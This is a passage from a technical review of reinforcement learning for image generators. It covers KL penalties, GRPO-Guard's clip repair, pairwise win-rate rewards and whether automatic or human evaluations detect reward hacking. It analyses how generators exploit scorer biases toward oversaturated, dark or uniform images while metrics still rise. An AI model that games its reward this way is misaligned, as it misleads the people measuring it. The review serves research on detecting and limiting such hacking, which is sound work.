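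GARDO matched the unpenalised run on GenEval and avoided most of that run's damage, though its HPSv3 score still ended below the original model's. The comparison with the ordinary penalty is not entirely fair. The penalised run did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so its $\beta$ of 0.01 acted at full strength. GARDO apparently kept this division, which would reduce its $\beta$ of 0.04 to less than 0.01 in any group with a standard deviation below 0.25. The penalised Flow-GRPO run of Liu and colleagues also reached 0.95 on GenEval, so that score is possible with the ordinary penalty.

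A fixed reference limits the generator's total distance from the original, while a reference that moves every hundred steps limits only how fast the generator moves away. A small bias shared by all three scorers could therefore move the generator far from the original without triggering the penalty. The selective penalty has the same weakness, since both the aesthetic scorer and ImageReward have given oversaturated pictures high scores.

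He and colleagues also applied GARDO to DiffusionNFT, a reinforcement learning method that adjusts the velocity predictions without computing step probabilities. GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval after 400 steps, compared with 0.72 for the ordinary penalty, and raised HPSv3 to 12.17. But diversity fell to 14.57 with GARDO and to 13.87 with the ordinary penalty. Keeping the generator close to a reference evidently does not guarantee variety under every algorithm. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) tested another adaptive form of the penalty on DiffusionNFT and reports fewer blank white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high.

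### Repairing the clip

GRPO already limits updates in a second way, by clipping the probability ratio. *GRPO-Guard* (October 2025) argues that in flow models this clipping restrains only half of the updates.

Let $\mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $\mu_\theta$ be the means of a denoising step before and after an update, and let $z$ be the noise the sampler drew. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then

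$$\log r_t = -\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2} - \delta\cdot z, \qquad \delta = \frac{\mu_{\mathrm{old}}-\mu_\theta}{\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}}.$$

The second term is positive as often as negative, but the first is always negative, so the ratio tends to fall below 1. If the code averages this expression over the 65,536 numbers that encode a picture, and each component of $\delta$ has size 0.02, the first term becomes −0.0002. The second has a standard deviation of only about 0.00008, because most of the noise cancels. With Flow-GRPO's clip range of 0.0001, the ratio then falls below the lower limit about 90% of the time and almost never exceeds the upper one.

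*GRPO-Guard* measured the ratios in Flow-GRPO and found that none crossed the clip's upper limit, but many crossed the lower one at the last step. Only the upper limit can stop updates toward high-scoring pictures, so those updates continued, while the clip still restrained updates away from low-scoring ones.

The repair adds the first term back and multiplies the result by $\sigma_t\sqrt{|\Delta t|}$, which leaves $-(\mu_{\mathrm{old}}-\mu_\theta)\cdot z$. This quantity centres on zero and varies much less from step to step, so both limits work. The method also divides each step's contribution to the loss by $|\Delta t|$. In Flow-GRPO, gradients differ by a factor of about 20 between denoising steps and are largest at low noise. The repair reduces that factor to about 2.5.

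When the reward was text accuracy, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 0.93 with the repair and 0.94 without it. A composite of three quality scores stayed at 99% of the original model's level with the repair but fell to 88% without it. When the reward was GenEval, the composite fell to 89% with the repair and 84% without it, so much of the damage remained even with the repair. Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for each reward and clearly preferred the image quality of the repaired method. Part of the benefit may come from the learning rate, which was cut to a third in the repaired runs on this generator.

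The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* compares the repaired clip with a KL penalty of 0.04. The penalty slowed learning in Flow-GRPO substantially, and learning was much faster with the repaired clip. When both versions used the penalty, the one with the repaired clip still kept higher quality. The paper's explanation is that the penalty restrains every update, while the clip removes only the excessive ones.

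Like GARDO's moving reference, the clip limits how fast the generator moves but not how far, because it compares the generator with its own recent version. The clip also works only when training makes several updates on the same batch of pictures. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) notes that if the generator makes new pictures for every update, the ratio is always 1 and only the KL penalty restrains training. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that no clip can correct a reward model that measures the wrong thing.

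### Training on fewer denoising steps

Xu and colleagues limited the generator's movement in another way when they trained Qwen-Image-2.0-RL. Training on all 40 denoising steps led to rapid reward hacking, so they trained on only a subset, mostly high-noise steps from the start, and the hacking slowed. They attribute this to the role of these steps in setting a picture's overall structure and meaning, which are harder to exploit than fine detail.

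The gradients measured in *GRPO-Guard* offer a related explanation. If low-noise steps produce the largest gradients, training on every step mostly changes how the generator finishes a picture, which is when texture and colour take shape. A scorer that rates vivid images higher can easily reward those changes.

Reward hacking can also damage the high-noise steps. *GRPO-Guard* found faults at every stage in a severely hacked generator. At high noise it settled too early on a simple layout with only the main subjects, and at low noise it left residual noise and artifacts. The same paper tested a weighting scheme from TempFlow-GRPO that gives more weight to high-noise steps and less to low-noise ones. The reward rose faster, but image quality also began to fall much earlier. Xu and colleagues give no measurements to support their choice of steps, so the benefit may come as much from training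 on fewer steps as from which steps they kept.

### Staying close to data

Some recent methods keep the generator being trained close to real data instead of to the original generator. Liu, He and Li's March 2026 survey describes one such method, DDRL, which penalizes the forward divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathrm{data}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$ instead of the usual reverse divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

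The direction of the divergence matters for aesthetic collapse. Suppose photographs and paintings each make up half of the reference images, but only 1% of the trained generator's images are paintings. The reverse divergence is then 0.64 and the forward divergence 1.61. If paintings fall to 0.01%, the reverse divergence rises only to 0.69, close to its maximum, while the forward divergence reaches 3.9 and keeps growing as paintings disappear. This is because the reverse divergence averages over the images the generator still makes, so a style that has nearly vanished has little effect on it, while the forward divergence averages over the reference images, half of which are still paintings.

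Minimising the forward divergence means making the real images as probable as possible, which is roughly the aim of a generator's first stage of training. This avoids tying the generator to a weak earlier model, but makes the result depend on the collection of real images. A strong generator may already produce better images than many in a large web collection, and a small, polished collection may lack whole styles. Liu, He and Li report that DDRL has worked at industrial scale.

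*Preserving Pretrained CFG Structure in RL for Diffusion Models* (November 2026) argues for controlling more than the generator's distance from the original model. Classifier-free guidance (CFG) makes pictures follow the prompt more closely by exaggerating the difference between the network's predictions with and without the prompt. The paper proposes a penalty that preserves the part of each update that agrees with the original model's guidance.

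Results from Xu and colleagues support this concern. When they trained without any guidance, rewards rose steadily, but the model gradually lost its ability to produce particular styles and the faces of well-known people. When they used guidance in both sampling and the update, training became unstable and the images collapsed. They settled on using guidance to generate the training images but not in the update, which kept training stable and preserved those abilities.

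## Where the benefit of pairwise rewards comes from

Pref-GRPO's sample pictures suggest that its reward is harder to exploit, which would make it less important to limit how far training moves the generator from its starting point. But Pref-GRPO changed what the judge sees, the form of the reward, and the judge itself, so a developer who copies only the wrong change may gain nothing.

### What normalisation does to win rates

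Wang and colleagues blame reward hacking on GRPO's division by a tiny standard deviation, but GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too. Four strictly ranked images therefore get the same advantages as four images with CLIP scores spaced only 0.001 apart. For a strictly ranked group of $G$ images, the standard deviation and the largest advantage are

$$\sigma_w = \sqrt{\frac{G+1}{12(G-1)}}, \qquad \hat A_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{3(G-1)}{G+1}}.$$

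For eight images these are 0.33 and 1.53, whether the best image is far better than the others or almost identical to them.

A judge that knows nothing also produces widely spread win rates. If a coin decides every comparison among eight images, the standard deviation is typically about 0.19. Now suppose that a judge picks the better image in each pair with a fixed probability $q$, and that its errors are independent. The expected variance of the win rates is then

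$$(2q-1)^2\,\sigma_w^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{G-1},$$

where the first term comes from the true order of the images and the second from the judge's errors. For groups of eight:

| Judge's accuracy | Typical deviation of win rates | Share of variance from the true order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.19 | 0% |
| 68% | 0.21 | 31% |
| 75% | 0.23 | 50% |
| 85% | 0.27 | 74% |
| 95% | 0.31 | 93% |
| 100% | 0.33 | 100% |

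After the division, the advantages have the same overall size in every row. Wang and colleagues cite the wide spread of Pref-GRPO's rewards as evidence that it suppresses illusory advantages, but a judge that picked winners at random would also produce widely spread rewards. The important column is the last one, which shows how much of the variance is noise. Lai and colleagues measured an accuracy of 68% for Pref-GRPO's judge on posters, and at that accuracy more than two thirds of the variance would be noise. The table is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent, since close pairs are harder to judge. Still, it shows that win rates can improve training only if they order the images more reliably than scores do, or if the distances between scores were harming training.

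### The same scores as win rates

Wang and colleagues tested the second possibility by keeping the pointwise scorer and changing only the form of the reward. UnifiedReward scored each image in a group alone, and the algorithm then counted how many of the other images each one outscored. FLUX.1-dev trained on these win rates, with no pairwise judge involved:

| Reward in training | UniGenBench | GenEval | UnifiedReward | Aesthetic score |
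|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 3.04 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 3.14 | 6.31 |
| The same scores as win rates | 64.32 | 68.13 | 3.20 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from the pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 3.26 | 6.52 |

Pref-GRPO scores 5.84 points higher than pointwise training on UniGenBench. Switching from pointwise to pairwise rewards added 0.70 of those points, and the other 5.14 came with the new judge. The 0.70 is uncertain because the paper lists untrained FLUX.1-dev at 61.30 in one table and 60.97 in another, a difference of 0.33. On GenEval, the switch to pairwise rewards accounted for about a quarter of the gain.

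The effect on colour was much larger. In the sample pictures, the generator drifted considerably less toward a dark style once the scores became win rates. It also ended with a higher UnifiedReward score than the generator trained to maximise that score, so the smaller drift was not simply due to less training. Wang and colleagues conclude that the relative objective is "the key stabilizing factor" and that the dedicated judge strengthens it. This is a fair reading of the pictures, though they come from a single run and nobody measured the darkness. On the benchmarks, however, nearly all the improvement in prompt-following came when the dedicated judge was added.

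It is less clear why the conversion helped with colour. It may have helped by limiting outliers. If seven images score about 3.0 and one scores 4.0, the outlier's advantage is close to 2.65 with scores but at most 1.53 with strictly ranked win rates. A scorer that occasionally gives a very high mark to a dark picture would therefore do less damage with win rates. The conversion cannot have helped by removing full-sized advantages from narrow groups, because win rates produce full-sized advantages in every group.

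When a group contains only two different scores, such as 4, 4, 4 and 3, converting them to win rates doesn't change the advantages, because the win rates also take only two values. UnifiedReward's ratings are coarse, so this probably happened often.

The explanation also depends on whether Wang and colleagues trained with the batch-wide standard deviation in Flow-GRPO's published code. If they did, converting the scores to win rates gave groups with similar scores more influence, yet the darkening lessened, so illusory advantages could not have been the main cause of the darkening.

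UnifiedReward-Think both compares images and writes out its reasoning, and either or both could explain the judge's contribution. Other results suggest that each can help. Lai and colleagues found that a written analysis made their pointwise scorer more accurate. Bai and colleagues' scorer, which writes a checklist and rates images one at a time, raised FLUX.1-dev's GenEval score by about as much as Pref-GRPO did. A cleaner test would use the original UnifiedReward, which can rate single images or compare pairs, to compare pairs without reasoning. If the result stayed near 64, reasoning would account for most of the judge's contribution.

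### One judge, asked in different ways

Chang and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of comparing images. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on rewards from a single judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and varied only how they queried it. In the versions that compare images, they read the verdict from the first token of the judge's answer, so the judge could not reason first.

The table shows how well each version's ranking of a group correlates with HPSv2.1's, and the results after 200 training steps. The win rate in this table is the share of prompts for which HPSv2.1 scored the trained generator's image above the original generator's, averaged over 16 or more training runs.

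| Way of asking the judge | Rank correlation with HPSv2.1 | Win rate after training | GenEval after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate each image alone | 0.33 | 56.2% | 68.0 |
| Show all eight together | 0.36 | 55.0% | 68.1 |
| Show all eight in eight orders, then average | 0.39 | 62.1% | 68.2 |
| Knockout rounds (Tournament-GRPO) | 0.39 | 60.4% | 68.2 |
| Compare pairs in one order | 0.41 | 62.6% | 68.3 |
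| Compare pairs in both orders, count votes | 0.48 | 63.2% | 68.6 |
| Compare pairs in both orders, add log-odds | 0.51 | 66.4% | 69.1 |

Showing all eight images together lets the judge compare them, and the reward is a ranking, but this version did no better than separate ratings, so comparing and ranking were not enough to improve the result. Averaging over eight presentation orders raised the result by seven points with the same number of judge calls as separate ratings. Across the seven versions, the trained generator tended to do better when the ranking agreed more closely with HPSv2.1, with a correlation of about 0.89 between the two columns. This is expected from the arithmetic if the benefit depends on how reliable the ordering is.

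HPSv2.1 appears on both sides of that relationship, so the relationship may be weaker than it looks. On GenEval, which checks objects rather than taste, the best and worst versions differ by only 1.1 points, and the untrained generator scored 67.0. Human raters preferred images from Swap-Pair, the last row, to images from the version trained on one-order comparisons in 54.6% of judgments (95% interval, 50.8% to 58.3%). Chang and colleagues did not ask raters to compare Swap-Pair with the version trained on separate ratings, so the main comparison between pairwise and pointwise rewards relies on automatic scores.

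In the same experiments, the reward released with Pref-GRPO had almost no advantage over UnifiedReward's pointwise score, in contrast to the large gain on FLUX.1-dev. The HPSv2.1 win rate was 57.4% with the pointwise score and 58.5% with Pref-GRPO, a difference well within the variation between runs. GenEval scores were 68.7 and 68.5, respectively. These experiments used a different generator and short training with only 64 images per step, so they do not refute Wang and colleagues' result, but they do suggest that the gain depends on the set-up.

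These runs also provide little evidence about reward hacking. Chang and colleagues extended five of the seven versions to 600 steps and found no sign of it. Average saturation stayed within 1.4% of the original generator's, and diversity was 94% of the original. But they did not extend the version trained on separate ratings, so there is no pointwise run to compare. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.4, ten times the value in Flow-GRPO's public settings, and may have prevented hacking under any of the rewards.

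### Two scorers on one backbone

A comparison from driving simulation separates the input from the rest of the scorer more strictly. In *ReinDriveGen*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a video generator to show unusual traffic events, such as a car spinning in place or rolling over. Their two scorers judged cropped pictures of vehicles using the same frozen image encoder, DINOv3, but differed in the small network on top. The pointwise scorer scored each crop separately, while the pairwise scorer took the features of both crops and output a preference.

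The pairwise scorer was right on 95% of test pairs and the pointwise scorer on 91%, so comparing the crops removed nearly half of the errors. Neither scorer generates reasoning, and the pairwise scorer has no order bias because it processes the crops in both orders and subtracts one output from the other. This is good evidence that comparison can make a judge more accurate.

The size of the difference may not carry over to human preferences. Zhang and colleagues made their pairs automatically, by giving the generator less guidance about the scene and treating the resulting vehicles as worse. The two crops in a pair showed the same vehicle in the same frame, which favours direct comparison. The pointwise scorer was also at a disadvantage because its scores had to lie between 0 and 1. The largest possible gap was therefore 1, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a probability of only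 73%, so the loss kept pushing the scores toward 0 and 1 even when the scorer had ordered a pair correctly.

Zhang and colleagues then used each scorer to train the generator on five driving scenarios for 200 steps. The pairwise reward produced vehicles with better shape and texture, while the pointwise reward brought limited improvement and occasional artifacts. The evidence is again sample pictures. This second experiment also changed the form of the reward as well as the scorer, because the pairwise reward was a win rate that counted a win only if the judge was more than 85% confident.

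That threshold addresses a weakness of Pref-GRPO, which can turn a trivial difference into a reward. With the threshold, neither of two nearly identical vehicles earns a win. In GRPO, a group with no confident verdicts would have equal rewards and produce no update. However, Zhang and colleagues used DiffusionNFT, so their experiment does not show how the threshold would work with GRPO's normalisation.

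The advantage of pairwise rewards comes from giving the judge both images at once when it is in use. Xu and colleagues found the opposite for training labels, but the two findings are compatible because both of their scorers rated one image at a time.

### A tournament with a constant total

Win rates also change what the algorithm optimises. Bay and Yearick note that with an ordinary score, subtracting the group's mean leaves the objective unchanged, and only dividing by the standard deviation alters it. But a win rate depends on the other samples in the group. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that with such rewards, subtracting the mean changes the objective too.

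For an image $x$, let $\text{own}(x)$ be the reward it can expect and $\text{ext}(x)$ the total reward the other images in its group can expect when $x$ is present. Without the division by the standard deviation, GRPO's average update is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\bigl(\text{own}(x)+\alpha\,\text{ext}(x)\bigr)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\bigr], \qquad \alpha=-\frac{1}{G-1}.$$

An update that raised the group's average reward would have $\alpha = 1$. In GRPO, $\alpha$ is negative, so the update rewards an image for lowering the rewards of the others, and the images compete in a zero-sum tournament.

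With win rates, the average reward cannot rise at all. Every comparison hands out exactly one win, so the win rates in a group always add up to $G/2$ and average one half. This holds for the original generator, for a much better one and for one that has collapsed. Since $\text{ext}(x) = G/2 - \text{own}(x)$, the term in the update becomes

$$\text{own}(x)-\frac{G/2-\text{own}(x)}{G-1} = \frac{G}{G-1}\,\text{own}(x) - \text{constant}.$$

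The generator therefore moves toward images that beat what it currently produces. This does not necessarily raise any overall score. Suppose a judge prefers photographs to paintings, paintings to drawings, and drawings to photographs. If a generator makes 60% paintings, 20% photographs and 20% drawings, photographs win 70% of their comparisons, paintings 50% and drawings 30%, counting comparisons within a style as half a win. Training makes photographs more common, which in turn gives drawings the advantage, and the generator can cycle among the three styles indefinitely.

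A pointwise scorer cannot produce such a cycle, because an image's score does not depend on what it is compared with. Su and colleagues describe this independence as an assumption of the Bradley–Terry model. Pairwise judges do not have to satisfy it, and Chang and colleagues show a cycle among images generated by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. But if a judge ranks images consistently, the tournament has a clear direction even if the average does not rise.

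Developers can no longer use the reward curve to track progress. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the current generator with the starting one every five steps, using the same random seed for both. The score starts at 0.5 and rises if the judge prefers the newer videos. This can reveal a generator that keeps changing without improving, but not errors in the judge's preferences, because the same judge makes the comparison.

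Gao and colleagues list Pref-GRPO's win rates as "harmless alone", because the factor $G/(G-1)$ only changes the size of the step. The theorem is therefore not an argument against the method's basic design. When a win rate is combined with another reward, the factor slightly changes the balance between the two. In a group of eight, a win rate added to a CLIP score has 8/7 of its nominal weight.

The theorem has more serious consequences for attempts to preserve variety. Win rates do not reward it, since a judge can pick a winner between two images in the same style as easily as between two in different styles. A developer might add a bonus for images that differ from the rest of their group. If the bonus averages the differences between pairs, GRPO gives it only

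$$\frac{G-2}{2(G-1)}$$

of the weight needed to raise the group's average. This is 3/7 for a group of eight and zero for a group of two. Gao and colleagues tested the prediction on a language model, with a reward that multiplied quality by diversity. With two answers per prompt, GRPO reduced the number of distinct answers among ten from 4.33 to 2.65. Their corrected method, which credits each answer with its effect on the whole group, raised the number to 4.56. They did not train an image generator, but the algebra applies to any samples.

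### A judge that prefers saturated images

Suppose a judge always prefers the more saturated of two images. A generator draws eight pictures of a garden with saturation levels of 50.0, 50.1 and so on up to 50.7, differences nobody would notice. Their win rates run from 0 to 1 in equal steps, and their advantages from −1.53 to +1.53. Training makes the more saturated pictures more likely, so the next group might range from 50.3 to 51.0, with exactly the same win rates and advantages. The process continues until the pictures are garish, while the average reward stays at one half.

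Using win rates instead of scores barely slows the generator's drift toward higher saturation. If saturation within a group is normally distributed, an image's saturation rank and its actual saturation have a correlation of about 0.98 in large groups. A pointwise scorer whose scores rise in proportion to saturation would therefore push the generator in almost the same direction, and almost as strongly, as win rates would.

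The judge's bias doesn't have to be absolute to determine how the generator changes over many groups. Suppose the judge picks the more saturated image only 52% of the time, and its choices are otherwise random. The most saturated image in a group of eight then has an expected win rate of 0.52 and an average advantage of about 0.11. In a single group, random variation in the verdicts hides this advantage completely. Over 1,000 groups, the advantages of the most saturated images add up to about 106, while the random part typically contributes about 32 in either direction.

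Order bias can be much stronger than this and still do less harm, because the generator can change an image's saturation but not its position. When Chang and colleagues compared pairs in only one order, the average win rate fell from 0.625 for the first image in a group to 0.376 for the last.

Pref-GRPO's images kept the look of the original FLUX.1-dev, which suggests that its judge does not strongly favour vivid or dark images, at least among those that appeared in training. That would be an advantage of this particular judge, not of pairwise rewards in general. Wang and colleagues could test this by repeating their conversion of scores to win rates with HPSv2. If the generator still oversaturates its images, the cause is HPSv2's bias towards saturated colours. If the colours stay natural, the cause was the size of the differences between HPSv2's scores.

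## Whether the measurements can detect reward hacking

Researchers would learn little from repeating the win-rate conversion with HPSv2 unless they could measure how much each generator had hacked its reward. At present they judge colour and style mostly by looking at sample pictures, and use automatic scores for everything else. Many of these scores come from models similar to the reward models.

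### Plotting a gold score against the reward

The standard test comes from research on language models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used one fixed reward model, called the gold model, in place of human judgement. The researchers trained language models on imperfect proxies for the gold model and tracked both scores. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the result, the gold score first rises with distance from the original model and then declines. The fitted curve is

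$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d), \qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the size of the proxy and its training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods with no separate reward model, using win rates judged by GPT-4 as the gold score.

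The curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to zero at $e$ times that distance. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score is 1.00 at $d=1$, 1.36 at the peak ($d=2.7$) and 0.98 at $d=5$. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a single measurement whether a model has barely trained or is far past the peak, so they need to plot the whole curve.

In that experiment, the gold model was correct by definition. Image researchers have no such model, so they use another scorer, which works only if it does not share the biases of the training reward. Suppose training lowers the true quality of the pictures by 0.3, while a bias toward vivid colour adds 0.5 to the reward. If the other scorer lacks this bias, its score falls by 0.3. If it has 60% of the bias, its score does not change, and if it has 80%, its score rises by 0.1 even though the pictures are worse.

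### Scores that rise with the damage

The FLUX.1-dev runs of Wang and colleagues show this problem. Training on HPSv2 left the pictures visibly oversaturated and training on UnifiedReward left them too dark, yet every quality measure rose:

| Quality measure | Untrained | Trained on HPSv2 | Trained on UnifiedReward | Pref-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 22.42 | 22.62 | 22.88 | 23.02 |
| ImageReward | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.38 | 1.44 |
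| Aesthetic score | 6.13 | 6.20 | 6.31 | 6.52 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.04 | 3.09 | 3.14 | 3.26 |

Wang and colleagues call the first three measures independent because none served as a training reward. But all three rank both damaged generators above the undamaged original. Pref-GRPO scores highest, perhaps because its pictures are better, but judged by these scores the HPSv2 run would also count as a success. Scores on the prompt-following benchmarks fell after training on HPSv2 but rose after training on UnifiedReward, so none of the paper's automatic measures detected the darkening in the UnifiedReward run.

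*GRPO-Guard* plots a composite gold score, which averages HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward after scaling each so that the original model scores 1. The composite fell when ordinary Flow-GRPO trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on GenEval or text accuracy. It rose to 1.16 when the reward was PickScore, even though the generator drew nearly identical faces from different starting noise and distorted body proportions. *GRPO-Guard* acknowledges that this is clear reward hacking. The composite seems to detect reward hacking when the training reward is a fixed rule, such as counting objects, but not when the reward is another model of human preference.

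Human raters noticed some problems that such scores miss. When Mao and colleagues had people compare Stable Diffusion 3 before and after Flow-GRPO training on PickScore, the raters preferred the trained model's aesthetics but judged its image quality lower.

Some common measures also fail to detect broken structure. Hong and colleagues tested DeQA and the aesthetic score on their 202 pairs of clean and flawed pictures, where guessing would pick the clean picture about 101 times. DeQA scored the clean picture higher in 104 pairs. The aesthetic score did so in only 84, which is 2.4 standard deviations below the number expected from guessing, so a generator might even raise its aesthetic score by drawing more deformed limbs. DeQA can detect some kinds of damage, since it fell sharply when Liu and colleagues trained on GenEval without a KL penalty.

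### Scorers and graders with a common origin

UnifiedReward is a particularly weak check on Pref-GRPO because the method's judge, UnifiedReward-Think, was built from it. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained UnifiedReward to reason before answering. For image generation, they reused the 36,000 image pairs that had been used to train UnifiedReward to compare images. UnifiedReward-Think can therefore inherit UnifiedReward's biases through both its weights and its training data. Pref-GRPO's higher UnifiedReward score may partly measure how well the generator has learned to produce images that these related models rate highly.

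*Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* took most of those pairs, 25,600 of them, from the Human Preference Dataset, a collection of 700,000 votes that is separate from HPSv2's training data despite the similar name. UnifiedReward still made a similar error, rating the oversaturated HPSv2 pictures above the originals, perhaps because people in both collections favoured vivid pictures.

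A short program can compute average saturation and brightness from the pixels, without a learned scorer. Chang and colleagues measured saturation this way in their Swap-Pair runs. If Wang and colleagues measured both in their saved pictures, they could show how quickly each run became garish or dark. They would need to compare each picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt, because some prompts call for a dark picture.

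*Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of comparison for a fault that cannot be detected from pixels alone. The generator tended to drift toward photorealism even when the prompt asked for an illustration. Because it is hard to judge from a single picture whether it is too photorealistic, a vision-language model compares the new picture with one from the original generator and picks the more photorealistic. It does this twice, once in each order. The paper uses the results to cancel rewards during training, but the same comparison would work as a measurement. Like the colour statistics, it detects only faults that someone has already identified.

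### Vision-language judges as graders

Large general models such as Gemini are further removed from the training rewards. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the judge for UniGenBench, agreed with the human majority on 83% of the 400 test points that Wang and colleagues checked. Cohen's kappa was 0.66, which means the agreement was about two thirds of the way from chance to perfect. The annotators agreed with one another 92% of the time. Each of the ten dimensions had only 40 test points, so the agreement for a single dimension is uncertain by about 12 percentage points either way.

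This supports using Gemini to check prompt-following, but not to detect reward hacking, since the test points do not cover unwanted colour and style. The 400 points came from models of varying strength, and the study did not test separately whether Gemini is more lenient toward a hacked generator. It may be, since *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) describes how brightening a picture, smoothing a face or writing a word from the prompt onto the picture can raise a vision-language judge's score without improving the match with the prompt.

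Asking a judge which of two pictures is better overall covers more faults, but judges can disagree about the result. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator with 32 billion parameters, on a single preference scorer at a time. One scorer was PickScore and the other was their own, trained on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where users choose between anonymous models' pictures. Two judges then compared the trained generators with the original on 1,000 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained generator won, with 95% intervals:

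| Only reward in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Arena scorer | 50.7% (48.0–53.3) | 41.7% (39.4–44.1) |
| PickScore | 46.1% (43.4–48.7) | 51.7% (49.2–54.1) |

According to Gemini, training on PickScore made the generator worse and training on the Arena scorer did no harm. GPT-5.4's verdicts were the reverse. The choice of prompts cannot explain the disagreement, since both models judged the same images. A study that used only one judge would have confidently reported which scorer leads to more hacking, and the other judge's results would have contradicted it.

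The judges agreed when the damage was greater. On Ideogram 4, a second generator, the versions trained on a single preference scorer won only 27% to 40% of comparisons with the original, regardless of the judge.

Judging each quality separately also helps detect reward hacking. In Gemini's overall judgments, the Arena scorer had a win rate of 50.7%, but faithfulness to the prompt fell below the original generator's level and kept falling as training continued. The overall rate did not show this decline because the trained generator matched or beat the original on aesthetics, which offset the loss.

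### What human votes can show

People can notice faults that no scorer measures, so their votes are the best gold score available, but small studies detect only large differences. *GRPO-Guard* used 100 pairs of pictures for each reward, and votes on that many pairs could split 60 to 40 by chance even if people had no preference. The voters clearly preferred the repaired method, which is good evidence that it hacks less under GenEval and text accuracy. The study did not include the PickScore run, where the composite score had failed and human votes were most needed. The pairs also contained no pictures from the original generator, so the votes do not measure how much quality the repaired method lost.

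Public arenas collect far more votes. Xu and colleagues report that Qwen-Image-2.0-RL gained 78 rating points over its base model and improved in all eight prompt categories. This makes it unlikely that the pictures got worse overall. But the rating applies to the whole training pipeline, including a final stage in which one model learns to imitate separately trained models for generation and editing. It does not compare pointwise with pairwise rewards, or this pipeline with another method.

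FLUX.2-dev improved by a similar amount after Ban and colleagues trained it on preference scores combined with checks on the prompt's requirements. Its Arena rating rose from 1133 ± 14 to 1202 ± 13, much more than the uncertainty in the two ratings. The 69-point gain corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons. Win rates based on Gemini and GPT-5.4 judgments had been between 57% and 66% for the final versions, so they were roughly accurate for a large improvement. The preference scorer was trained on votes from the same site, so its scores may reflect the voters' tastes. That matters less than it would with an automatic grader, because people judge the new pictures and can reject a fault that the scorer missed.

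A generator's rating can rise even when it hacks its reward. An earlier version of the same generator, trained without the photorealism check, gained 57 points in the arena. When Ban and colleagues examined 205 failures from that version's best checkpoint, they found two recurring hacks: garbled text that nobody had requested, and the drift toward photorealism. In one case, the prompt named a storybook illustrator, but the picture looked like a photograph. If such failures affect a minority of prompts, most voters never see them, and the gains on other prompts outweigh them in the rating.

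Arena votes are even less likely to reveal aesthetic collapse. A voter sees one picture from each model and cannot know that the model generates almost the same face for everyone else. Detecting this requires a measure of diversity, such as the one He and colleagues used to evaluate GARDO.

### Comparing methods at the same distance

Even a perfect gold score can mislead if one method has trained less than another. *GRPO-Guard* compares its runs after equal numbers of steps, but uses a lower learning rate for the repaired method. The comparison is still informative because both versions reached similar rewards. Researchers cannot match Pref-GRPO with a pointwise method by reward, because Pref-GRPO's average win rate is one half throughout training.

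Researchers can measure a generator's distance from the original generator whichever reward they trained it with. In a flow model, this distance is the sum of the KL divergences of the denoising steps, so researchers need to use the same sampler and noise level for every generator. They can then compare human ratings at several distances. If pairwise rewards reduce hacking, the pairwise-trained generator should produce better pictures than the pointwise-trained one at the same distance, or keep improving to a greater distance before its pictures get worse.

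Whether a KL penalty appears to reduce reward hacking can depend on whether models are compared at equal reward or at equal distance from the starting model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty raised the proxy score that a language model reached at a given distance, but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. A model trained with the penalty could therefore look less hacked at the same reward only because it had moved less. The Flow-GRPO runs of Liu and colleagues, with and without the penalty, reached nearly equal rewards, so they do not show whether the penalty produces better pictures at a given distance.

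The 2024 study of language models compared methods by KL distance and used the same comparison to test a correction for a known bias towards long answers. The correction changed the curve of win rate against distance, but win rate still declined at larger distances, and the correction may have made the decline worse. A penalty on saturated colour could fail in the same way if training led the generator to exploit another feature.

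Published image experiments meet only some of these requirements. *GRPO-Guard* tests the KL penalty at only one strength and on one reward, and plots the results by training step. *iADD* comes closer by matching its methods on reward and on diversity. Chang and colleagues averaged many runs and measured both saturation and diversity, but they compared the versions after equal numbers of steps and had no long pointwise run. Wang and colleagues compared pointwise and pairwise rewards without matching distance or diversity.

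Ban and colleagues trained each version only once, which they list as a limitation. They computed their intervals by resampling the prompts, so the intervals reflect variation between prompts but not between training runs. They also report the best of five checkpoints, chosen on the same 1,000 prompts, which hides any later decline.

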